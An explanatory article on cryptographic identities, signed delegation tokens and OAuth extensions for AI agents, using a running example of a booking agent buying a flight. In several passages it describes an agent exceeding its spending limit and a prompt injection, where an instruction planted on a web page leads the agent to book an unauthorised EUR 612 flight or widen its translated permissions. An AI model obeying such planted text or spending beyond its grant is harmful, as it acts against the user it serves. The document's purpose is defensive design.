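# Cryptographic identities and signed delegation tokens for AI agents

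## What an agent's key, identity and token each prove

An AI agent here is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other services. Its cryptographic identity is a name tied to a secret key, which the agent uses to sign what it sends. A signed delegation token states that a named agent may act for a named person or organisation within set limits, and is signed by a party that a service already trusts. Engineers want both because most agents today work with somebody else's credentials, which are the data that a party presents to prove who it is or what it may do. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a figure of 21.9% for the organisations that treat agents as identities in their own right. The rest run them on shared API keys, which are fixed secret strings that a program sends with each call, or on credentials inherited from people.

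Take Maya, who asks an agent to book a cheap flight for at most €400. The travel company that runs the agent keeps three identical copies going to share the load (replicas), and the copy that picks up Maya's request hands the payment to a separate sub-agent. At 09:14 the airline's booking service accepts an order. The entry in its log might look like this:

```
09:14:22  booking created  EUR 389  user=maya
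```

Or like this:

```
09:14:22  booking created  EUR 389  principal=maya  agent=trip-agent  instance=replica-2
```

Both entries are accurate. The difference matters on Friday, when Maya finds a second ticket on her card, for €612. If the log has only the first kind of entry, the airline's staff cannot tell whether Maya, an agent or a thief bought it. Services often log an agent's call exactly as they log the user's own, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards. With the second kind of entry, the airline can ask the travel company what replica 2 was doing at the time, and the company can shut down replica 2 while the other two keep running.

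The second entry is also weak if the airline copied the agent's name from the incoming request, because any program could have put that name there. "instance=replica-2" is evidence of which instance sent the request only if the airline checked it against something that other programs cannot produce.

### Keys and signatures

A key pair is two related values that a program generates together. The private key stays secret and the public key can go to anybody. In the scheme that NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) sets out for US federal agencies, the signer first runs the message through a hash function, which condenses data of any length into a short digest, and then computes a signature from the digest and the private key. The verifier hashes the message again and checks the signature against the public key. With *m* for the message, *H* for the hash function, *sk* for the private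 key and *pk* for the public key:

signature = Sign(*sk*, *H*(*m*))

Verify(*pk*, *H*(*m*), signature) = valid or invalid

If the agent signs an order for €389 and someone changes it to €889 on the way, the digest changes and the signature check fails. The airline needs only the agent's public key to run this check, and that key can't be used to create signatures.

A message authentication code (MAC) is a checksum computed with a secret that the sender and receiver share. It exposes tampering as well as a signature does, but it can't show an outsider which of them wrote the message, because anyone who can check a MAC can also make one. In a dispute over the €612 ticket, a MAC on the order would prove little to an outsider, since the airline could have produced the order itself.

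A public key is a number, and it doesn't show that it belongs to Maya or the travel company. Someone the verifier trusts has to vouch for the link between the key and a name. Much of the difficulty with agent identity is in establishing that link rather than in the mathematics.

### Maya's token, field by field

The usual container for signed statements of this kind is the JSON Web Token, or JWT. Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015), in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, define it as a set of claims, meaning name/value pairs about a subject, encoded as a string short enough to travel with a web request. A signed JWT has three parts with periods between them: a header that identifies the algorithm, the claims, and the signature. The encoding is not encryption, so anyone who gets hold of such a token can read it. Decoded, the claims in a token for Maya's booking might be these (the notes on the right are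 not part of the token):

```
{
 "iss":   "https://login.airline.example",  issuer: who signed it
 "sub":   "maya-4821",                      subject: whose account
 "aud":   "https://api.airline.example",    audience: who may accept it
 "scope": "flights.search flights.book",    what it permits
 "iat":   1791363600,                       issued 7 Oct 2026, 09:00 UTC
 "exp":   1791365400,                       expires at 09:30 UTC
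 "jti":   "b7f0-19c2"                       serial number
}
```

When the token arrives, the booking service decodes the header and confirms that it accepts the algorithm listed there. It then verifies the signature with the login server's public key. It must reject the token if its own name is missing from the audience field, which stops a hotel from reusing a token meant for the airline. It compares the expiry time with its own clock, perhaps with a few minutes' leeway, and finally checks whether the scope covers the request.

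An auditor learns very little from being told that a system uses JWTs, because what a token proves depends on which fields the issuer filled in and how the token was secured. The JWT standard makes the issuer, subject, audience and expiry claims optional, so a token that never expires and isn't limited to a particular service is still a well-formed JWT. The only signing options that every implementation must support are one MAC algorithm and "none", which means no signature. Each application has to reject the tokens it does not want. Jones and colleagues also warn that nobody can rely on a token's contents in a trust decision unless they are cryptographically secured, typically with a key verifiably under the issuer's control.

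Maya's token doesn't mention an agent, so it is the kind of token that produces the first log entry. It also doesn't include the €400 limit, which appears only in the sentence Maya typed to the agent. The scope "flights.book" covers a €3,890 fare as well as a €389 one. Each service defines its own scope values, so a price cap would need a value or field that the airline had agreed to recognize and enforce.

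### OAuth's four roles

The login server issued that token under OAuth, the standard way for people to let one application access their account at another. Before OAuth, people gave the application their password, and *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems this caused. The application had to store the password and got far more access to the account than it needed. The owner could not cut off one application without cutting off all of them, and a break-in at any one application exposed everything behind the password.

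OAuth gives the application its own credential and separates four roles. The resource owner, here Maya, can grant access. The client, trip-agent, is the application that requests access on her behalf. The resource server, the airline's booking service, holds the resource and answers requests for it. The authorization server, the airline's login server, authenticates the parties and issues access tokens, which are time-limited credentials that the resource server checks before it serves a request.

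In Maya's case, trip-agent sends her browser to the airline's login page. She signs in there, so her password never reaches the agent. She then approves searching and booking, and the login server sends her browser back to trip-agent with a code. Trip-agent authenticates to the login server and exchanges the code for an access token, which it presents with each call to the booking service. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2023) is a later draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes most internet standards. It consolidates the OAuth standard and drops insecure features but keeps the same four roles.

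None of this is new, but people still skip it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent deployments, says it has quickly become common for people to give agents their personal and work credentials. OAuth was created to solve this problem.

### What "the agent" refers to

An OAuth client is an application, and Hardt's definition doesn't specify where it runs or how many copies there are, so three replicas of an agent can share one client identifier. South observes that an agent's identity today is often just this client ID, and calls it uninformative. Part of the problem is that people use "the agent" for at least six different things, and a key can belong to any of them.

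| Meaning | In Maya's case | What a key at this level leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that chooses the next step | Which of the many products built on that model made the call |
| Software product | Trip-agent as its developer ships it, possibly to several firms | Which firm was running it |
| Deployed agent | The travel company's own set-up of trip-agent, with its instructions and tools | Which replica acted |
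| Agent instance | Replica 2, with Maya's request in its context | On whose authority it acted |
| Operator | The travel company | Which of its agents acted |
| Principal | Maya | Whether she acted herself or software did |

Otsuka and colleagues make some of the same distinctions. They note that two deployments of the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) count as one identity at the model level, even if they behave differently. The same configured agent may run as thousands of simultaneous processes. Infrastructure teams can already give each running process an identity, and SPIFFE is the best-known way to do it. But a process is not quite an agent instance either. One process can hold Maya's conversation and those of forty other customers at once, each with its own context and course of action, so a key for the process would not separate them.

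The payment sub-agent needs its own column of answers because it may run on a different model and at a different company from trip-agent. Maya is the only entry the two certainly share.

### Authentication, authorization and accountability

Authentication establishes who is calling. Authorization determines whether that caller may do what it asks. Accountability means being able to trace an action to whoever carried it out and whoever allowed it. For agents that act on a user's behalf, South splits authentication into two parts. The service has to authenticate the agent's software, and somebody also has to authenticate the user and record what the user agreed to.

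A system can have one of these without the others. A shared API key gives permission with almost no authentication, since anyone who obtains the key can make the call, as NIST points out in its post on agents. Replica 2 could prove its identity and still have no permission to spend €612. An airline could check identity and permission correctly at 09:14 but record only "user=maya", so on Friday its staff couldn't tell from the record which agent had acted or what it had been permitted to do.

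An agent impersonates a user when it uses the user's credential in such a way that only the user appears to services and in logs. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693), an extension to OAuth, states that when A impersonates B, A has B's rights within some defined context and is "indistinguishable from B in that context." The issuer can restrict an impersonation token to a narrow scope, a short time or a single use, and some parties in the identity system may know that A is using it. Maya's token above is limited to two scopes and half an hour, but the airline still sees only Maya.

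With delegation, trip-agent keeps its own identity. Maya grants it some of her authority, and everyone who receives the token can see that trip-agent is acting for her. Jones and colleagues call this a composite token because it has to carry information about both parties, and their standard defines the act claim to identify the acting party. They leave the choice between impersonation and delegation to local policy, whereas South wants delegation to replace impersonation for agents. South has the better case, because an agent picks its own steps and Maya may learn of one only from her bank statement. When a back-end server makes the same call every time a user presses a button, the user knows what happened, so a record that names only the user loses little information.

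### Who can use the token

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in the same ways as any other holder, without proving control of a key. The login server's signature on Maya's token stops a thief from editing it, for instance to push the expiry past 09:30. But a thief who copies the token unchanged presents the same valid signature that trip-agent would. Every place a token might end up is therefore a risk, and Jones and Hardt advise against putting tokens in web addresses, partly because servers are so likely to log the address. Agents create more such places. NIST's post mentions unprotected keys and tokens in configuration files, markdown files and logs.

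Proof of possession adds a second check, on the presenter. The issuer ties the token to a public key, and the presenter must show at the time of use that it controls the matching private key, so a copied token is useless by itself. This is also called "holder-of-key", as the IETF's *Proof-of-Possession Key Semantics for CBOR Web Tokens (CWTs)* mentions; a CWT is the binary counterpart of a JWT. A thief who takes both the token and the private key still passes the check, as does an intruder who never sees the key but can make the agent's machine sign with it. If all three replicas hold the same private key, the check confirms that one of them is calling, but not which.

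### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes. NIST's signature standard also treats it as evidence that can be used to convince a third party that the claimed signatory made the signature, a property called non-repudiation. That conclusion holds only if the public key belongs to the claimed signatory and nobody else had access to the private key, and the mathematics establishes neither condition. The standard itself states that the system's security depends on keeping private keys secret.

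It is often fair to assume that nobody else can use the key on a person's smart card, but this is a strange assumption for an agent, whose key sits on a machine that the travel company controls. The company's administrators can usually copy the key or have the machine sign whatever they like. Replica 2's signature on the €612 order is therefore decent evidence against the travel company, but much weaker evidence that replica 2 placed the order, rather than an employee or a cloned replica. Otsuka and colleagues argue that nobody can enforce an instance's uniqueness without binding it to hardware, because anyone with the model weights can run many copies at once.

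A valid signature doesn't rule out a stolen key, and it also doesn't show that the agent understood its instructions or chose well. If replica 2, while comparing fares, reads a web page where someone has planted an instruction to book a particular €612 flight, it may obey, which security researchers call prompt injection. The signature on the order would still be valid, because nobody stole a key or altered a message. It would also be valid if the agent had misread "at most €400" as a limit per leg, or had stayed under the limit but picked a flight with two changes and a night in an airport to save €6. Otsuka and colleagues explain that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. Evidence of understanding or good judgement has to come from somewhere else, such as a record of what Maya asked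 for and what information the agent had when it chose.

### Five questions for every case

Systems that give agents keys and tokens differ mostly in how they answer five questions.

1. Who holds the key? It may be Maya, the travel company, the airline's login server or replica 2 itself. Whoever can use a key can act under its name, so the answer is also the list of suspects when something goes wrong.

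2. What unit does the key or token name? A credential for trip-agent as a whole cannot single out replica 2, however strong the cryptography.

3. How does the credential identify the principal? A JWT's subject has to be unique only among the names that its issuer uses. "maya-4821" means something to the airline and nothing to a hotel. Some credentials leave the principal out altogether, and the service has to infer her from the account in use.

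4. What must the verifier trust? At the least, it must trust whoever linked the public key to a name. Often it must also trust the login server's record of what Maya approved, and the travel company's assurance that the process with replica 2's key is in fact running trip-agent.

5. How does the authority end? If the booking service checks only the signature and the expiry time, Maya's token works until 09:30 whatever she does. Had she changed her mind at 09:05 and withdrawn her approval, the 09:14 booking would have gone through all the same. The payment sub-agent may hold a second token derived from hers, and under Jones and colleagues' token exchange the two have no tight link: revoking the first does not, as a general rule, revoke the second.

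## The three-token proposal of South and colleagues

The access token in Maya's example identified her account but not trip-agent. To address this, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three tokens. One describes Maya, one describes the agent, and the third, which Maya signs herself, records what she allows that agent to do. The airline could then verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent acts for, and whether that person permitted the action. Most of the same authors argued for the design again in *Position* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML.

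### The earlier idea: an ID for each instance

The agent's token builds on *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system. It defines an instance as a context window (the text a model can draw on at a given moment) together with its initial user, so Maya's chat with trip-agent would be one instance. The ID would hold an identifier, such as "trip-agent:8831", and a set of attributes. The attributes it tentatively suggests are documentation for the system, a database of its past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. Those linked IDs are meant for cases like a phone scam in which one agent starts many sub-agents at different companies. An investigator with one sub-agent's ID could follow the links back to the first agent and its user.

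The airline can rely on such an ID only if the ID is unaltered, comes from its claimed author, and belongs to the instance presenting it. Chan and colleagues think existing technology can ensure all three, through encrypted connections, signatures, and methods for binding an ID to an agent's output. The airline also has to trust the author, but their paper doesn't cover that trust or the accuracy of the ID's attributes. They do point out that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 but, as of April 2024, had not updated its system card (the model's public documentation) since the first release. A signed link to that card would have passed every check and still misinformed the reader.

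This kind of ID identifies the calling agent to the airline, but it doesn't show that Maya agreed to anything. Chan and colleagues thought attaching a user identifier might be appropriate only in high-stakes settings. South and colleagues identify the user in every delegation, add a signed grant with limits, and build all of this on login systems that websites already use.

### What the tokens contain and who signs them

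Those login systems run on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that lets people sign in to one site with an account they hold elsewhere. The company that checks the password, called the OpenID Provider, issues an ID token with information about the person.

| Token | Contents | Issuer and signer |
|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | Information about Maya, as in any ordinary login | The OpenID Provider |
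| Agent-ID token | A unique identifier for the agent, and optionally its documentation, capabilities, limitations and links to other AI systems | Not named in the main description; an OpenID Provider in an appendix |
| Delegation token | References to the other two tokens, the limits of the grant, and an expiry time or revocation address; optionally a summary of the goal and an address for logs | Maya |

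South and colleagues don't prescribe field names. A delegation token for Maya's booking might look like this:

```
{
 "user_id_token_hash":  "9f2c...",    digest of Maya's ID token
 "agent_id_token_hash": "41ab...",    digest of trip-agent's token
 "purpose":   "book one cheap flight",
 "sites":     ["api.airline.example"],
 "actions":   ["flights.search", "flights.book"],
 "max_price": "EUR 400",
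 "exp":       1791365400,             expires at 09:30 UTC
 "revoked":   "https://id.example/revoked"
}
```

Using *H* for the hash function and *sk* for a private key, as before, Maya's signature is:

signature = Sign(*sk*(Maya), *H*(limits, *H*(user's ID token), *H*(agent-ID token)))

The two inner hashes tie the grant to particular copies of the other tokens. If someone swaps in another agent's ID token, its digest won't match the one Maya signed, and the airline can reject the request. But a fresh login token won't match either, because its new timestamps change the digest. This hardly matters for a half-hour flight search, but an agent that watches fares for three weeks would need either a new signature from Maya or a grant that refers to something more stable than the token. South and colleagues offer the hash only as one example of a reference, so their design allows the second option.

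Maya's signature is the unusual part, because in ordinary OAuth she only clicks a button and the authorization server signs. South and colleagues want her own signature to prevent forgeries and to ensure that she knowingly granted the privileges. But most people don't have a signing key, so her phone or browser would have to keep one for her, and the airline would have to find out which public key is hers. The user's ID token in this design is an everyday login token, which doesn't normally include that key. In an appendix, South and colleagues suggest that the OpenID Provider could issue the delegation token instead. That would be easier to build, but the airline would be relying on the provider's record of a click, much as it does now.

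### Maya's booking under the proposal

1. Maya signs in to her OpenID Provider. The provider verifies her password or passkey and issues her ID token. Nobody has checked anything about the agent yet.

2. The travel company registers trip-agent with the provider as Maya's delegate, perhaps in the background when it sets up the agent for her. The provider can verify that the request belongs to Maya's login session. South and colleagues describe no inspection of the software, so the description of trip-agent is only as good as the information in the registration.

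3. A language model turns Maya's request into limits. Maya reads them and signs the delegation token. Only she can verify that the limits match what she meant.

4. Replica 2 sends the airline an order for €389 with all three tokens. The airline verifies the signatures on the two ID tokens, recomputes their digests and compares them with those in the delegation token. It then verifies Maya's signature, checks that the grant hasn't expired or been revoked, and compares the order with the limits.

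5. The airline accepts the order and records both Maya and the agent in its log.

If replica 2 then tries to buy the €612 ticket, the airline refuses. South and colleagues give a similar example in which websites automatically block any purchase that exceeds a web-browsing agent's spending limit. This is a clear improvement on a token that says only "flights.book".

But this still checks only one order at a time. Each of the three replicas could present the same delegation token and buy a €389 ticket, because each order would be under €400. The airline could prevent this by keeping a running total for each token. If the grant covered several airlines, none of them would see the total, and someone else, perhaps Maya's bank, would have to track it.

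The description of the three tokens also doesn't require proof of possession, so unless the airline adds it, a thief can use copies of all three until they expire or Maya revokes the grant.

A signed limit might also help Maya in a legal dispute. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a court can hold a principal responsible for an agent's act if a third party reasonably believed the agent had authority to perform it, even if the principal never gave that authority. South and colleagues think verifiable delegation would reduce the need for this doctrine, although they say it is still uncertain how agency law will adapt to AI agents. An airline that had received a token with a €400 cap would find it hard to argue that it reasonably believed the agent was authorized to spend €612.

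### Turning "at most €400" into a rule

South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "book a flight", from limits on resources, meaning the data, websites and tools that an agent can use. They would rely on resource limits for enforcement and write them in a structured language such as XACML, an established format for access policies. Ordinary software can check a web address or folder name against a list and get the same answer every time, which it can't do with an instruction like "find something cheap".

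The alternative is to rely on the model to follow Maya's written instruction. South and colleagues accept that plain language is easier for users and can express nuances that formal rules miss. But a phrase like "sensitive data" means different things in different contexts, and an attacker may be able to make a model ignore a limit through prompt injection. A rule enforced outside the model still holds if someone tricks the model. If a prompt injection on a web page causes replica 2 to order the €612 flight, the airline's software can still reject the order because the price exceeds the €400 limit.

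In the method South and colleagues propose, the user writes an instruction, a language model translates it into structured rules, and the user reviews the rules before they take effect. In their example, a user lets an agent read and write the directories for a project called projectAlpha but wants to keep the agent out of the financial folders. The model lists the project's resources and denies access to one called "financials2023". The user corrects the rule if necessary and approves it.

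This could go wrong. If the project team keeps its invoices in a folder called "misc", the model may well list "misc" among the permitted resources, and the user may not notice. In Maya's case, the model might write the limit as €400 per leg, which would allow a €780 return flight. If she taps "approve", she will have signed the wrong limit.

South and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers can miss subtle errors and that long policies are harder to check. An attacker might also use prompt injection in the translation step to make the model write a broader rule than the user asked for. Even a correct rule can go out of date as new resources appear. Sometimes another company has to enforce the rule, and the €400 cap has no effect if the airline ignores that field.

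South and colleagues are still right to keep enforcement out of the model. The translation into rules happens before the agent starts reading strangers' web pages, and Maya can inspect the result. But they leave testing the translation's accuracy to future work, which is a large gap because the software will enforce a rule even if it was mistranslated.

The same difficulty arises when trip-agent hands the payment to the sub-agent. South and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent reply with its own structured interpretation of the limits, for either the user or the first agent to approve. If Maya approves it, she has one more thing to read, and if trip-agent does, a language model is again deciding whether a limit is correct.

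### OIDC-A: one token from the server

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) gives more of the detail that a programmer would need. Despite its name, the September 2025 specification is one person's proposal, not an adopted standard. Under this proposal, the authorization server puts information about the agent and the delegation into a single ID token. The required fields cover the agent's type, model, provider and instance, and whoever most recently delegated authority to it. A field for limits such as Maya's price cap is optional.

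So is the delegation chain, a list of every handover from the original user to the current agent. For Maya's payment it might contain two steps (simplified here):

```
step 1  from maya-4821   to trip-agent  09:02  flights.search flights.book
step 2  from trip-agent  to pay-agent   09:13  flights.book
```

The airline must check that the times are in order, that it trusts the issuer of each step, and that the recipient of step 1 is the giver of step 2. It must also check that no step grants more than the giver had, enforce any limits, and apply its own policy, which might include a maximum chain length. Here pay-agent no longer has permission to search, so the authority has narrowed as it should. If the chain gave pay-agent "flights.cancel", the airline would reject it.

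Nagabhushanaradhya also tells services to validate the signatures on the steps, but only "if steps are individually signed". If they aren't, the airline has only the authorization server's signature over the whole token, and it has to trust that server's record of who delegated what. Maya approves the delegation at the server and doesn't need a key of her own. OIDC-A therefore avoids the practical problem with South and colleagues' delegation token, but there is no signature from Maya to show in a dispute.

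It also recommends attestation, which is signed evidence about the software and environment behind a statement. The airline would compare measurements of the agent's platform with known-good values and check that the evidence is fresh. Such evidence is much better than a name typed into a registration form, but someone has to publish known-good values for every release of trip-agent. If trip-agent calls a language model over the network, a measurement of the travel company's server also wouldn't by itself establish which model answered.

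### Who vouches for the agent?

The agent-ID token is the weakest of the three tokens South and colleagues propose. They don't say in their main description who issues it. In their appendix, where two agents authenticate each other, an OpenID Provider in the agent's home domain issues it. That provider may have a lot of information about Maya, who logs in with it every day, but its only information about trip-agent may be what someone entered at registration.

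South and colleagues suggest that model vendors such as OpenAI and Anthropic could act as OpenID Providers themselves or work with one. Unlike an outside login company, a vendor that hosts an agent can see which model it runs on. But the vendor would be vouching for its own product, and it may never have examined the instructions and tools that the travel company added. A travel company that runs everything on its own machines would have to vouch for itself.

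*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes identity binding, which links an agent to a legally recognized person or company, from certification, which provides assurance about the agent's properties and behaviour. For the travel company, a login provider could plausibly handle identity binding and an auditor could handle certification. The identity could be available only to authorized parties, for instance in a legal case. Identity binding is probably more useful to the airline, because when Maya complains on Friday, its staff need a company that will answer for the €612 ticket more urgently than they need the model's version number.

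### Thousands of requests

In the October 2025 white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South, the three-token proposal's own lead author, projects that users will face thousands of authorization requests as agents multiply, and will start approving them by reflex. In one of the paper's scenarios, a marketing analyst tells an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it gets the most clicks, and the agent makes hundreds of calls within seconds. At ten seconds per request, a thousand requests would take nearly three hours to review.

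A delegation token reduces this load, because one signature from Maya covers every call within the limits. Signing in is still a chore, though. South and colleagues compare it to setting up a new email client and logging in to one service after another. An agent could skip these logins by presenting the delegation token directly, but the service would have less assurance that the token is still fresh.

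South's main remedy is to have a user or administrator set a policy in advance, with budgets and limits on data, and to ask for approval only when a request looks risky. The user gets fewer questions because the initial grant is broader. South concedes that such grants conflict with least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access it needs. The white paper also includes a version in which the user approves the plain-language instruction and the system works out the rules. In the January paper, the user reviewed the rules. Maya would no doubt prefer to skip that review, but it was her only chance to notice "per leg".

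The proposal also poses a privacy risk, because a provider that handles every login can see which services Maya's agents use and build a profile of her. South and colleagues mention using a different pseudonym for each service. This would stop the airline and the hotel from matching their records of her, but the provider that assigns the pseudonyms could still connect them. Their other option is W3C Verifiable Credentials, a format for signed claims that an agent can present without going through one central provider each time. This would address the problem more directly, although they expect it to need extra work on functions that OpenID Connect already has, such as revocation.

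### What developers have built since

By the time of the ICML paper, developers had built various prototypes, some of them in response to the January preprint. Many use the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to tools, or A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents. According to South and colleagues, the prototypes concentrate on authentication and basic scopes, do little about robust agent identifiers, and often depend on a one-time approval in a browser. South also lists Microsoft and Okta among the companies with identity products for agents, and reports that the products don't work together well. Neither account describes a working system that combines all three tokens.

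None of these works reports a field evaluation. They give no figures for how often a model mistranslates an instruction, how often users catch the error, or how many requests people read before they begin to approve everything. In the ICML paper, South and colleagues answer objections about complexity and unreliable translation by arguing that even an imperfect system would bring immediate security benefits. This is convincing for hard limits, because it is clear without a study that an airline protects Maya from a €612 order by refusing it. It is much less convincing for translated permissions. Researchers could test those at fairly low cost by showing a few hundred people instructions like Maya's next to rules with planted errors, and counting how many press "approve".

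## OAuth tokens that name both the user and the agent

The delegation token that South and colleagues proposed needs Maya's signature, and most people have no key to sign with. In OAuth token exchange (RFC 8693), the airline's login server signs instead. It checks one token for Maya and another for trip-agent, then signs a new token that names both. Jones and colleagues published the standard in 2020, and their typical example is a back-end server that has to call another server for a user. The standard isn't specific to AI, but several proposals for agents now build on it.

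### Two tokens in, one token out

A program that wants a new token sends the login server an old one. This is the subject token, and it represents the party on whose behalf the program is asking. The program can add an actor token, which represents the party that will use the new token. Trip-agent already has a subject token, because Maya's approval at 09:00 produced one. Its actor token comes from whatever system gives the travel company's software its identities. Without the labels for token types, the request looks like this:

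```
grant_type     token-exchange
subject_token  (Maya's token)           on whose behalf
actor_token    (trip-agent's token)     who will act
resource       https://api.airline.example
scope          flights.search flights.book
```

The server then works through the request.

1. It authenticates the program that sent it. Jones and colleagues let each deployment decide whether to do this, but they warn that without it, anyone who steals a token can trade it for others.

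2. It validates both tokens.

3. It decides whether trip-agent may act for Maya. Her token can settle this with an optional claim, `"may_act": {"sub": "trip-agent"}`. If the claim is missing, the server follows its own policy.

4. It signs the new token and returns it.

Decoded, the new token might contain this:

```
{
 "iss":   "https://login.airline.example",
 "sub":   "maya-4821",                    on whose behalf
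 "aud":   "https://api.airline.example",
 "scope": "flights.search flights.book",
 "exp":   1791365400,                     expires at 09:30 UTC
 "act":   { "sub": "trip-agent" }         who is acting
}
```

The airline can now log both names. It still can't identify replica 2, although a server that can distinguish the replicas could put a more specific name in the act claim. Jones and colleagues restrict that claim to information about the actor's identity, so an expiry time or a spending limit for the agent doesn't belong there.

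The act claim appears only if trip-agent sends an actor token and the server's policy allows delegation. Without the actor token, the new token names only Maya.

The exchange also doesn't guarantee that the new token is weaker than the old one. In Jones and colleagues' example of delegation, the two input tokens have 50 seconds left when the server issues a token that lasts an hour. If the airline's server did the same at 09:29, trip-agent could book flights for Maya until 10:29, although the token she approved expired at 09:30. The token above keeps her original expiry time because this imaginary server is set up to copy it. Jones and colleagues recommend narrow scopes and short lifetimes but leave both to whoever deploys the system.

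### Asking Maya about the agent

Jones and colleagues don't specify how the program first obtains the subject token. Maya might have approved "Travel Company" on the airline's login page without ever seeing the name trip-agent. The server would then be adding an agent to a permission she gave to an application.

Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025), of the software company WSO2, tried to close this gap in *OAuth 2.0 Extension* by bringing the agent into the ordinary OAuth login. They treat the app Maya uses and the agent behind it as separate parties, so in this version the travel company's app is the client and trip-agent is the actor.

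1. Trip-agent tells the app that it needs to book a flight and gives its identifier. The app tries the airline's booking service, which refuses because the app has no suitable token.

2. The app sends Maya's browser to the airline's login server with a new parameter, `requested_actor=trip-agent`. The server must check that it recognizes this agent.

3. Maya signs in. A consent screen shows her the app, the agent and the scopes, and she approves.

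4. The server sends the app a short-lived, single-use code, which it has tied to Maya, the app and trip-agent.

5. The app sends back the code with trip-agent's actor token. The server checks that the subject of the actor token is the agent Maya approved, and issues an access token.

6. The app tries the booking service again.

The fifth step is the valuable one. If another of the travel company's agents, refund-agent, tried to use Maya's approval, it could present a perfectly valid actor token and the server would still refuse, because she had agreed to a different agent. The access token then has a separate field for each party:

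```
 "sub": "maya-4821",               the user
 "azp": "travel-company-app",      the client application
 "act": { "sub": "trip-agent" }    the agent
```

Senarath and Dissanayaka promise explicit user consent, but their draft says only that the server "MAY" show a consent screen and that the screen "SHOULD" identify the agent. A server could therefore comply with the draft without ever showing Maya the name "trip-agent".

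They are also inconsistent about who receives the access token. In their overview, the server gives it to the app, which makes the call and may pass the result to the agent, but in the detailed steps the server issues it to the agent. This matters on Friday because, if the app holds the token, "agent=trip-agent" in the airline's log describes a request that the app's code sent, and somebody who controlled the app could have sent it without involving trip-agent. The token in their sample response is also a bearer token that lasts an hour, so a thief who used a copy of it would appear in the log as trip-agent.

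Senarath and Dissanayaka acknowledge that the whole flow depends on authenticating the agent securely, but leave the method to others. They also cover only one agent at a time and give no rules for sub-agents.

No working group adopted the draft. The latest version dates from 25 August 2025 and expired in February 2026. In June 2026, the IETF's document tracker classed the draft as an individual submission and marked it "Expired & archived" (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025). The authors could revive it by posting a new version.

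### The payment agent joins

At 09:13, trip-agent hands the payment to pay-agent and sends it a token addressed to pay-agent. To place the order, pay-agent needs a token addressed to the airline, so it makes an exchange of its own. The token it received becomes the subject token, and it adds its own actor token. The server can record the handover by putting one act claim inside another:

```
{
 "iss":   "https://login.airline.example",
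 "sub":   "maya-4821",
 "aud":   "https://api.airline.example",
 "scope": "flights.book",
 "exp":   1791365400,
 "act": {
   "sub": "pay-agent",                    acting now
   "act": { "sub": "trip-agent" }         acted earlier
 }
}
```

The outermost act claim identifies the current actor, and the earliest actor is the most deeply nested.

The airline can read all of this, but under the standard it must consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor, here pay-agent, when it decides whether to accept the order. Jones and colleagues call the earlier actors "informational only". Suppose the airline has banned trip-agent for hoarding seats. It can refuse an order that trip-agent sends directly. But if the same order comes through pay-agent, trip-agent's name appears only in the inner claim, and the standard doesn't allow the airline to refuse the order for that reason.

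The rule is reasonable because there is little evidence for the inner names. Neither agent signs the handover, so the airline has only the last issuer's account of it, as with unsigned steps in OIDC-A. Pay-agent proved its identity to the server at 09:13, but the token the airline receives doesn't include that proof. If the server left out trip-agent or replaced it with "hotel-agent", the signature would still be valid.

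Within one company, this is hardly a problem. The airline already relies on its own login server to identify Maya, so it loses little by relying on the same server for the list of agents. The problem is more serious when several companies issue tokens in turn. Suppose pay-agent's company runs its own authorization server and the airline accepts tokens from it. When Maya complains about the €612 ticket, pay-agent's company would benefit from a record showing that the order came from trip-agent, and its own server wrote that record.

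The nested claims also don't show what each agent was permitted to do. The airline sees a list of names and the scope of the last token, whereas Nagabhushanaradhya's delegation chain includes a time and a scope for every handover.

Several individual drafts from 2026 try to provide better evidence. *OAuth Chain Delegation* (2026) describes a separate claim for the delegation history and keeps `act` for the immediate actor. *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026) addresses the reliance on the last issuer with signed receipts that show which issuer added each actor. Both drafts appear in the IETF's archive, but the IETF has not endorsed either one.

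### Agents that sign each step

Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, have the agents sign as well. The four of them work at Oracle, JPMorgan Chase, Telefonica and Aryaka. In their design, the server gives each piece of work a random identifier that stays the same in every token, and an agent signs a "step proof" before it passes the work on. For pay-agent, using the same notation as before, the proof is roughly:

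proof = Sign(*sk*(pay-agent), workflow ID, previous digest, user, [trip-agent, pay-agent], next recipient, time)

The server then hashes this proof and combines the result with the previous digest:

new digest = *H*(previous digest, *H*(proof), workflow details)

Maya's booking would go like this:

1. Trip-agent asks the login server to open a workflow. The server returns an identifier and a random starting value, which stands in for the previous digest.

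2. Trip-agent signs a proof that lists itself as the only actor and pay-agent as the next recipient. The server verifies the proof and issues a token that contains the first digest, under the server's own signature.

3. Pay-agent checks the token it receives. It signs a proof that lists trip-agent and then itself, includes the first digest, and identifies the airline as the next recipient.

4. The server confirms that the first token was meant for pay-agent and that pay-agent has added only itself to the list. It issues a token for the airline with a second digest.

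The airline doesn't join the chain by receiving the token. It would do so only if it used the token to call somebody else.

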